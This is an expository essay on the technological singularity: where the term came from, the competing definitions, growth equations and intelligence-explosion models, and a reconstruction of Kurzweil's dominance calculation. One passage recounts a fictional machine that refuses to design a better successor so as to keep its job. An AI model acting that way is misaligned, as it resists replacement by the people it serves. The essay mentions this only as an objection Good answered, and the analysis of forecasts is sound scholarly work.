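# The technological singularity as the point where nonbiological intelligence dominates biological intelligence: definitions, tests and forecasts

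## What "the singularity" refers to and where the word came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, usually in the form of minds more intelligent than human ones, changes the world so quickly or deeply that life afterwards no longer resembles life before. Writers on the future borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics and have applied it to several different events. These include a machine outthinking every living person, machines beginning to design their own successors, and computing growing until most of the thinking on Earth happens outside biological brains. The events could come decades apart, and some could happen without the others, so anyone assessing a claim that the singularity is near first needs to know which event is meant.

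### From von Neumann's conversation to Kurzweil's book

The first known use of "singularity" in this setting is known only from Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who was a founder of game theory and a pioneer of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, published after von Neumann's death in February 1957, Ulam (1958) recalls that they discussed the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue.

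Later writers have credited the remark to von Neumann himself, but the text doesn't establish that he made it. Ulam puts other words of von Neumann's in quotation marks just before this sentence, but not these, and he doesn't say which of them brought up a singularity. Ulam describes technical progress in general bringing an end to human affairs as people knew them. He doesn't mention thinking machines in the remark, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata.

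*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, brought thinking machines into the idea of the singularity and described how they could surpass people. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

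Writers who quote Good often leave out that proviso. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, both end their quotation just before it. Without the proviso, the passage reads as a promise, but Good himself wrote that the machine's value to the world would be enormous but that "the sign is uncertain".

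Good also answered two objections, and his answers show that much of his case was guesswork. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no evidence for this figure, though his step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines depends on it. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

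Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for what Good had called an explosion. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes his recollection that he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The entry's earliest printed citation is his short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that novelists could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story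 more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back and keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) more carefully separated the event from its cause, which is the creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence. In the event that follows, greater intelligence drives progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence on a shorter time scale, and people have to discard their old models of how the world works. Vinge listed several ways this could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the natural human intellect,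 which could bring about a singularity without nonbiological intelligence dominating biological intelligence.

Vinge knew both earlier texts and explained how his view differed. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He took Ulam's account to mean that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the defining feature of the singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A world in which gadgets and discoveries accumulate faster than anyone can follow, but no mind rises above the human level, might therefore fit Ulam's sentence but would not meet Vinge's definition.

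Ray Kurzweil made nonbiological intelligence central to the idea of the singularity in his popular 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Nonbiological intelligence, in his usage, runs on manufactured hardware, including any inside an enhanced human brain. The book's first chapter defines the singularity as "a future period" of technical change so rapid and so deep in its effects that it transforms human life irreversibly. In the questions and answers that accompany the book, nonbiological intelligence first matches the range and subtlety of human intelligence, a step Kurzweil calls "just the precursor". It then gains access to its own design and improves itself in ever shorter cycles. In this account, the singularity comes when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow.

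Kurzweil holds that nonbiological intelligence doubles in capability every year while biological intelligence stays essentially fixed, so that sooner or later "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence will predominate". He says "our" because he expects people to merge with their machines, and a summary published with one of his chapters lists as a core feature of his singularity that most "human" intelligence becomes nonbiological. But he treats predominance and the singularity as separate milestones, placing the first in the 2030s and the second in 2045. Equating the two therefore dates the singularity roughly a decade earlier than he does.

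### What the word means in mathematics and in physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. For example, 1/x is undefined at zero and grows without limit near it. A function can also stop behaving regularly without growing to infinity. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained the mathematical half of his analogy in this broader sense, as the loss of some regularity.

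Ulam's phrase supports the same reading. His readers would have known "essential singularity" as the technical term for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, but comes arbitrarily close to every value. A page later he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting history as "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. That method can fail at a singularity. Ulam doesn't connect the two remarks, so this is only an interpretation, but they suggest that the original image was more about the limits of extrapolation than infinite speed.

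Most people who picture the singularity as a curve have the infinite version in mind, and here the kind of growth makes all the difference. Sandberg sets out the standard equation. Let X be the stock of knowledge or technology, and let it grow at the rate

dX/dt = gX^φ

where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. Start with X at 1 and g at 0.1 per year: X reaches about 2.7 after ten years and about 22,000 after a hundred. That is a very large number, but X stays finite at every date however long anyone waits. If φ equals 2, the solution is X = 1/(1 − 0.1t). Now X is 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after nine years and eleven months or so, and at ten years it has no finite value. This is a finite-time singularity, and steady doubling never produces one.

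Chalmers gives an example about computers that has the same shape. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines of human-level intelligence take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time speed would have doubled infinitely many times. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics forbid this, since no process can speed up forever. But speed and intelligence might still rise quickly toward the physical limits, and he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near those.

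Kurzweil also writes, in a passage of the book that PJ Media reprinted, that growth rates stay finite. Mathematically, he says, there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and the change looks like a break only from the limited standpoint of people today. Sandberg complains that the word has led critics to assume a literal mathematical singularity and then dismiss the idea as unphysical. That objection applies to predictions of infinite progress, but Sandberg found few people, if any, who consider such progress plausible.

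The metaphor comes from black holes. A black hole has a singularity at its center, where the known laws of physics no longer hold, and an event horizon around it, a boundary from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. A text from the Long Now Foundation draws this distinction and quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that both the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity. Vinge's 1983 comparison was with the center. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's archive of predictions, he explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

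Kurzweil compares the singularity to an event horizon but draws a milder conclusion than Vinge, whose strong wording, taken literally, would leave little room for reasoning about what comes after. Kurzweil says that it is hard to see past the horizon, but that people can reason about the future just as physicists have worked out a good deal about the inside of black holes without visiting one. He does so at length in his book.

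Claims about a growth curve and claims about a horizon also need different evidence. Someone who claims that a quantity is heading for a finite-time singularity has to name the quantity, and others can then fit the curve to check whether it bends upward as predicted. A horizon is a limit on what an observer can see, and it depends on the observer's position. An astronaut who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. So the fact that life goes on as usual can't refute a claim that humanity has passed the event horizon.

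### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is close to what later writers call a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it excels in only one domain. It is less clear how much counts as "greatly". Chalmers proposes that a superintelligence be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, but he admits that this presupposes some way to compare intelligence between very different systems.

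Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". He suspected that strong superhumanity would require more than speed, although he found it hard to say what. To illustrate, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself, or designs its successor, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Good's argument and Kurzweil's redesign cycle both depend on it. It is distinct from superintelligence, because human researchers might build a superintelligence through ordinary work without it, and a program might improve itself for a while and then stall far below the human level.

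Whether the loop explodes depends on how large each gain is compared with the last. If a system makes itself 10 percent better and each new version manages another 10 percent, capability compounds without limit, and it compounds faster and faster if each round also takes less time than the one before. But if the easy improvements come first and each gain is half the previous one (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), the system improves forever without getting more than about 21 percent above where it began. Good's argument establishes that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better machine, but not how much better.

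### The order in which to judge a claim

A claim about the singularity needs a definition, then a measure, then a threshold, because each depends on the one before. The definition has to specify which event is meant, since the events described by Ulam, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil could each happen without at least one of the others. If the claim is that nonbiological intelligence will dominate, the measure is what to count, such as raw calculations, economic output, scientific discoveries or control over decisions. The threshold is how much would be enough on that measure, such as bare equality, a clear majority or some enormous multiple.

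Once those are settled, the claim can be tested by an observation that would turn out one way if it were true and another way if it were false. The date should come last, although it is usually in the headline. Two forecasters can agree on every fact about computers and still name years far apart, because one is predicting when machines will match people and the other when people will no longer be able to follow what machines do.

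## Deciding which definition a speaker is using

In his 2010 survey, Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use and named people who held them. He didn't give tests for the meanings, so the last column here gives a sign that an observer could look for.

| Meaning | A proponent | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Ray Kurzweil | A chosen measure of technology grows exponentially or faster |
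| Self-improving technology | Gary William Flake | Each generation of tools shortens the work on the next |
| Intelligence explosion | I. J. Good | A system designs a smarter successor, which does the same, and the gains don't shrink |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | A system greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains |
| Prediction horizon | Vernor Vinge | Beyond some date, careful forecasts do no better than guesses |
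| Phase transition | Valentin Turchin | A new kind of organization takes control, such as a human super-organism |
| Complexity disaster | Didier Sornette | Crises come at ever shorter intervals until growth breaks down |
| Inflexion point | Theodore Modis | The pace of change peaks and begins to fall |
| Infinite progress | Few, if any | Data follow a curve that becomes vertical at a definite date |

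The meanings of "singularity" overlap, and many writers use several at once. Sandberg thinks even Vinge did so in his 1993 essay. Sandberg's three major groups of meanings are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

Some of the nine definitions require opposite evidence. The pace of change has to keep rising if the singularity is accelerating change, but has to peak if it is an inflexion point. Modis collected turning points in the history of life and technology and found that an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil replotted the same turning points and concluded that the rate of such shifts doubles every decade.

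### Three schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and self-described believer in an intelligence explosion, grouped views of the singularity into three schools in a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of accelerating change is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change in the future as in the past. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI and other inventions will arrive.

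The school he called the event horizon is the prediction horizon in Sandberg's list. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and the school's core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do would require being as intelligent as that mind, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would require playing as well as Deep Blue.

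The intelligence explosion school's core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly.

Yudkowsky says that the core claims support one another. If technological progress speeds up further progress, tools that improve on human intelligence will arrive sooner than most people expect. Those tools would let intelligence improve itself, and the resulting smarter minds would make the future different in kind. They would also be a reason for change to keep accelerating.

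The strong claims tend to contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If nobody can foresee what superhuman minds will do, the forecaster cannot justify any figure for 2099. But if the self-improvement loop runs like a chain reaction, the figure is far too low, because the past doubling rate depended on how fast human engineers work.

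The strong claims about unpredictability and about explosion also conflict, since "superintelligence will follow quickly" is a prediction about what happens after machines pass people. A weak chess player can't foresee Deep Blue's moves but can safely predict that it will win. Someone who accepts this distinction between predicting moves and predicting outcomes can keep much of both schools, but can no longer call what follows "absolutely" unpredictable.

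Yudkowsky also complains about definitions with no argument behind them, such as defining the singularity as an inflexion point, the moment when technology develops fastest. Nothing further follows from this definition, and he asks what would make that moment interesting.

### Four questions to put to a claim

Four questions distinguish most of the definitions: whether progress speeds up, whether a machine improves its successor, whether prediction fails, and whether one kind of intelligence overtakes another.

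A speaker can answer yes to any one of these questions and no to the other three. Progress can speed up because there are more human researchers every year. Machines can improve their successors by smaller and smaller amounts until improvement stalls. Prediction can fail for reasons unrelated to superior minds. Sandberg describes a model by the physicist Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand adjust to each other in turn, prices can become chaotic, and small uncertainties about today's market grow until forecasts are worthless. Machines can also overtake people at a slow, steady pace, as a later example shows.

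Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, collected sixteen definitions and left the seventeenth for the reader to write, which makes the list good material for practice. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, defines the singularity as the point at which the next five minutes bring more change than the last million years. His definition concerns only the speed of progress, but it implies a specific rate. When a quantity grows exponentially, each doubling adds about as much as everything that came before, so Kelly's definition amounts to a doubling time of five minutes.

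Michael Anissimov defines the singularity as greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress, and he explicitly excludes progress driven by humans. He therefore answers yes to the questions about both overtaking and speed, and he requires the overtaking to cause the speed. A boom in biotechnology run by human scientists wouldn't meet his definition, however fast it went.

The futurist John Smart expects technology to develop autonomously, surpass humans in mental complexity, or improve itself almost instantly, with the rest following soon after. His definition therefore includes self-improvement and overtaking humans, but not unpredictability, because he rejects the idea that people will be unable to comprehend what comes next.

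The oldest statement in the collection dates from 1847, when R. Thornton, editor of the *Primitive Expounder*, worried that calculating machines might one day "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" and then produce ideas beyond human understanding. His statement includes both self-improvement and the failure of prediction, more than a century before Good and Vinge.

A speaker's vocabulary is a poor guide to which definition they are using. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that humanity was past it. The phrase "event horizon" suggests Vinge's meaning, in which prediction fails. But *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) takes it as a metaphor for a point of no return, reached when a system can improve itself on its own. That claim is about machines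 and their successors, so it needs quite different evidence from a claim about forecasting.

The scale and speed a speaker expects also help identify the definition. Sandberg notes that some writers mean one system or small group pulling ahead of everyone else, while others mean a change in the whole economy. Some expect it to take as long as a computation, and others as long as a historical era. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) belongs at the slow and global end because it presents the singularity as the continuation of a rise in complexity that has been accelerating since life began.

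### How much speeding up is enough

Sandberg's growth equation, dX/dt = gX^φ, makes the question about speed precise. Let X start at 1 and let g be 0.05 per year. If φ is 1, X = e^(0.05t). For any other φ the solution is

X = [1 − (φ − 1)gt]^(−1/(φ − 1))

When φ is above 1, the bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/((φ − 1)g), when X becomes infinite.

| φ | X after 10 years | X after 20 years | When X becomes infinite |
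|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | Never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | Year 200 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | Year 40 |
| 2 | 2.00 | Infinite | Year 20 |

After a decade, the curves for φ = 1 and φ = 1.1 differ by about one percent, which is less than the error in most historical statistics, yet only the curve for φ = 1.1 reaches infinity in a finite time. A prediction of a finite-time singularity from a short run of data therefore depends heavily on the assumed form of the curve.

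In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the most famous curve of this kind to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. It predicted that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that has now passed. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026—they got it all wrong* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

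Von Foerster's prediction is a fair example of the "infinite progress" meaning, in that even he doesn't seem to have believed in the infinity. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold population down. They did so long before the date he published, and Sandberg notes that population stopped fitting the curve around 1970.

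In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) later fitted a version of the equation with random shocks to estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BCE. Gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. His result corresponds to a φ of about 1.55, and output in the fitted model becomes infinite in a median year of 2047. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, he argued that too much of the debate had been about whether φ equals 2. Any value above 1 leads to a singularity if the curve is projected forward.

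Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks, so output might greatly increase, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. He also reports the best evidence against acceleration: US output per person has grown very steadily since 1820, averaging 1.7 percent a year. Whether a speaker sees progress as speeding up therefore depends a good deal on whether they are looking at the past twelve thousand years or the past two hundred.

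The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits a similar history without a curve that runs to infinity. In the model he prefers, world product has grown in three exponential modes. It doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. The growth rate is steady within each mode and rose more than a hundredfold in each transition between modes.

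On this model, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry were earlier singularities. Sandberg classes them as phase transitions and finds that only this model implies past singularities. A speaker who uses the word this way is predicting another such transition. Hanson calculates that if it resembled the earlier ones, the world economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which would be astonishingly fast but still exponential growth.

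The model fits well, with an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best curve of von Foerster's type, which became infinite in 2004. But it has more adjustable parameters than that curve and includes very few changeovers to extrapolate from. Hanson tried to date the next changeover by assuming that industry would last for as many doublings as farming or hunting had, and got 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed by the time he wrote.

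Growth since then has also been slower than the fit implies. In the model, industry becomes the larger part of the economy in 2020, when output should be doubling about every 12.5 years. According to Roodman, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dX/dt = X log X, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. X eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Similarly, some measure of AI might grow by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If that pattern continued forever, growth would keep speeding up without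 producing a finite-time singularity.

Whether progress is exponential also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is logarithmic, as Ord points out, and the same programs have improved exponentially on the underlying scale, which compares the odds of winning. A claim of exponential progress is therefore indefinite unless the scale is known. Claims about a finite-time singularity are more robust in this one respect, because taking the logarithm of a measure doesn't change whether or when it becomes infinite.

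### A loop worked through

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) addresses the question about machines and their successors with a model that can be solved on paper. The model begins at the point where machines can already do a computer scientist's work. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on AI.

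dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation says that money buys machines, which join the community. The second says that a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. With a community of 1, Solomonoff wanted computing power per dollar to double every four years, as he took it to be doing, and this makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Combining the two equations removes x and leaves

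dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes this equation behave like the growth equation with φ = 2, and c becomes infinite after a finite time for any positive R. An R of 1 means that, at the starting price of computing, a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff printed a time to infinity of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his figures are about a tenth of a year too long, which doesn't affect the argument. More importantly, the time to infinity depends only weakly on spending, since a hundredfold cut makes it less than five times as long.

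Solomonoff gave dollar figures for the middle case. He guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines would match the world's computer scientists. If hardware kept improving at the same rate, all 10,000 together would cost $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1.

In that case the community doubles after 5.3 years, when the machines in it equal the people. It reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9. The growth from a hundredfold to infinity takes about six weeks. The parity point and the infinite point are more than five years apart in the same model, and a speaker could call either one the singularity. Solomonoff thought that "infinity is a bit high" and that the equations would break down before then. He expected only that the community would grow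 at least a hundredfold.

The model's weakness is that it lets the time in which computing doubles in power shrink from four years toward zero as c grows, although real improvements take time to make. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He proves that if the generation time can't fall below some fixed length, capability can't become infinite by any date, no matter how much each trip adds. For a singularity, the trips have to shorten quickly enough that their total time is finite. Halving the time on every trip, as in Chalmers's example of processor speeds, is quick enough. If the trips take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, and there is no singularity.

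Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on the generation time. Rewriting the software around an AI model might take seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that an explosion would begin at the exponential pace of human research, speed up as the generation time fell, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. He adds that this would be no reason to relax, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year.

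Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, also find that any fixed lag between making an improvement and using it prevents the explosion in their models. They show that even without a lag, such a model determines the date only loosely. Their central values, taken from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, correspond to a φ of 1.39. With that φ, if capability starts out doubling about every four and a half months, it becomes infinite after 16.65 months in the smooth equation.

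If progress comes instead in randomly timed steps, each of which doubles capability, the middle 90 percent of outcomes run from 9.7 to 31.9 months. An observer would need nine steps to tell an explosion from steady growth with a 5 percent chance of error. On average, the ninth step comes after 17.3 months, when less than two months remain. Li and colleagues insist that these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Even so, a loop of this kind might be hard to recognize until it was nearly over.

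### Overtaking without acceleration

Dominance doesn't require accelerating growth. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows as a + bt. If humans score 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 3 points a year, machines reach parity in year 30, twice the human level a little after year 63, and ten times the human level in year 330. At this steady rate, they eventually pass any dominance threshold, however high.

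The machines' annual rate of improvement falls throughout, from 30 percent in the first year to 3 percent around parity and 0.3 percent when they are ten times ahead. Showing that AI progress was slowing would therefore refute the claim of accelerating change, but not the claim that nonbiological intelligence will come to dominate.

Progress of three points a year might not feel slow to the people living through it. The model is based on Yudkowsky's suggestion that people notice differences between minds near the human level far more readily than differences between minds well below it. Machines improving at a constant rate would seem stuck for decades and would then appear to pass quickly through the narrow range between a dull person and a brilliant one. Public astonishment at a new AI system is therefore weak evidence that progress has accelerated.

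Sandberg regards another of Hanson's models, on the economics of machine intelligence, as essentially a linear takeover too. In this model, computers at first make workers more productive. As the price of AI falls, machines begin to replace workers, and wages fall along with the price of computers. The economy could pass from mostly human to mostly machine labor within a few years, even though the model doesn't assume that faster growth makes technology advance faster. Machines overtake human labor first and this speeds up the economy, which is the reverse of the usual order.

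Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. He notes that the weak kind may follow linear or even slower growth.

To illustrate, he assumes that people are 100 times ahead of machines and that machines double every 18 months. The weak singularity comes after about ten years. Machines take over their own design at that point, and the strong singularity comes about two years and two months later. A tenfold error in the starting gap would move the dates by less than five years. But the two-year interval depends entirely on how machine designers affect the rate of progress. If their intelligence raises that rate only logarithmically, the strong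 singularity never comes.

Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because it avoids an argument about how much intelligence is enough. A quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold, so he concludes that a strong singularity would bring every other kind with it. This holds only for thresholds on that same quantity. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but its reliability on the task has only reached 100 percent. The system might still be worse than a person at most other things.

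Kurzweil's claim that nonbiological intelligence will predominate describes a weak singularity with a margin added. The claim doesn't require any physical process to reach infinity, so showing that none can doesn't count against it. Exponential improvement in computers isn't enough to establish the claim, because the date also depends on how far behind biological intelligence they started and on what is being compared.

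## Reproducing Kurzweil's calculation of machine dominance

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated how many calculations per second (cps) a human brain performs and projected how many a fixed sum of money would buy in later decades. The arithmetic takes only a few lines. Most of the argument is his theory of why computing keeps getting cheaper, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

### The law of accelerating returns

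Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolutionary processes speed up because the methods developed at one stage help to create the next. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with the same feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each improvement shortens the work on the next one, and the computing power a dollar buys grows exponentially.

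Kurzweil expects each kind of hardware to follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a period of fast growth and a levelling off. Moore's law describes one such curve, for transistors on flat chips, and he predicted that it would end by 2019. He counts those chips as the fifth kind of computing hardware, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one kind neared its limits, engineers moved to another, and he thought three-dimensional circuits would come next. The S-curves together form one long exponential that can continue after any one technology levels off.

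The usual objection is that exponential growth exhausts its resources, as when rabbits multiply in a new habitat until the food runs out. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on its own accumulated designs, human ingenuity and changing markets, and that it won't approach the physical limits of computation this century. That is a reason to think engineers could find a successor to each kind of hardware, but his only evidence that the successor will arrive on time is the four past changeovers.

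Kurzweil also claims that the growth rate is increasing. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but his line curved upward. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book, attributes this to investment: as computers become more cost-effective, people spend more on improving them. The industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than $1 trillion in revenue by 2005.

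The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns this into equations. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N times V. If W₀ is the knowledge at the start, the solution is

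W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, which keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite, as in Ord's X log X example. Suppose knowledge starts out doubling every two years while spending doubles every ten. After ten years knowledge is doubling every year, and after twenty years every six months.

The result depends on the assumption, which Kurzweil doesn't test, that a given amount of computing and money always raises knowledge by the same percentage. This is equivalent to setting φ to 1 in Sandberg's growth equation. If later discoveries are harder to make, so that φ is 0.5, knowledge no longer grows double exponentially. It settles into ordinary exponential growth at twice the growth rate of spending, which in the example means doubling every five years. Kurzweil calls his model conservative because separate inventions multiply one another's effects, but that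 concerns how much knowledge improves computers, not how hard new knowledge is to get.

For forecasting he uses a formula fitted to the twentieth-century machines, where S is the cps that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^[6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00]

Kurzweil's formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second (cps) for the year 2000. The doubling time for this figure is nearly 14 months in 2005 and falls to a little over 8 months by 2045.

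### The calculation, line by line

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the forecasting group AI Impacts, reconstructs Kurzweil's 2005 argument from the text of his book. The figures are all powers of ten, so anyone can check them.

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | Kurzweil's estimate | 10^16 cps |
| All human brains | 10^16 × 10^10 people | 10^26 cps |
| What $1,000 buys in the early 2030s | Projection | 10^17 cps |
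| New hardware per year, early 2030s | 10^17 × ($10^12 ÷ $10^3) | 10^26 cps |
| What $1,000 buys in the mid-2040s | Projection | 10^26 cps |
| New hardware per year, mid-2040s | 10^26 × ($10^12 ÷ $10^3) | 10^35 cps |
| Margin over all human brains | 10^35 ÷ 10^26 | 10^9, or a billion |

The brain estimate affects the dates more than the population figure does. Ten billion people was too high for 2005, but the true number would have moved the dates by less than a year if computing power doubled annually. Kurzweil's 10^16 cps is his estimate for reproducing what each region of the brain does. The appendix gives 10^19 cps for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection, which is a thousand times more and would require ten more doublings.

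Kurzweil draws three thresholds from these trends. The first is the predominance of nonbiological intelligence in the 2030s. He gives no figure for predominance, but the plain meaning is more than half. In his questions and answers, Kurzweil says tiny robots in the brain will bring it about. An implant that started with a thousandth of the brain's capacity and doubled every year would match the brain after ten years. The date of predominance therefore depends mainly on when people get such implants.

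The second threshold, yearly parity, is reached when the computers produced in one year have the same raw capacity as all living human brains. This falls in the early 2030s, whether or not people have merged with machines. Kurzweil says this is not the singularity because it doesn't yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He places the singularity in 2045, when he expects a year's production to have a billion times humanity's capacity.

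### Do the dates follow from the growth rates?

AI Impacts points out that the calculation compares a flow with a stock. The 10^26 cps is the capacity that factories add in one year, whereas human brains are capacity that already exists. A proper comparison would also count machines from earlier years that still work. If production doubles every year, last year's machines add half of the latest year's output, those of the year before add a quarter, and so on. The whole stock therefore can't be more than twice the latest year's output, and counting it would bring parity forward by a year at most.

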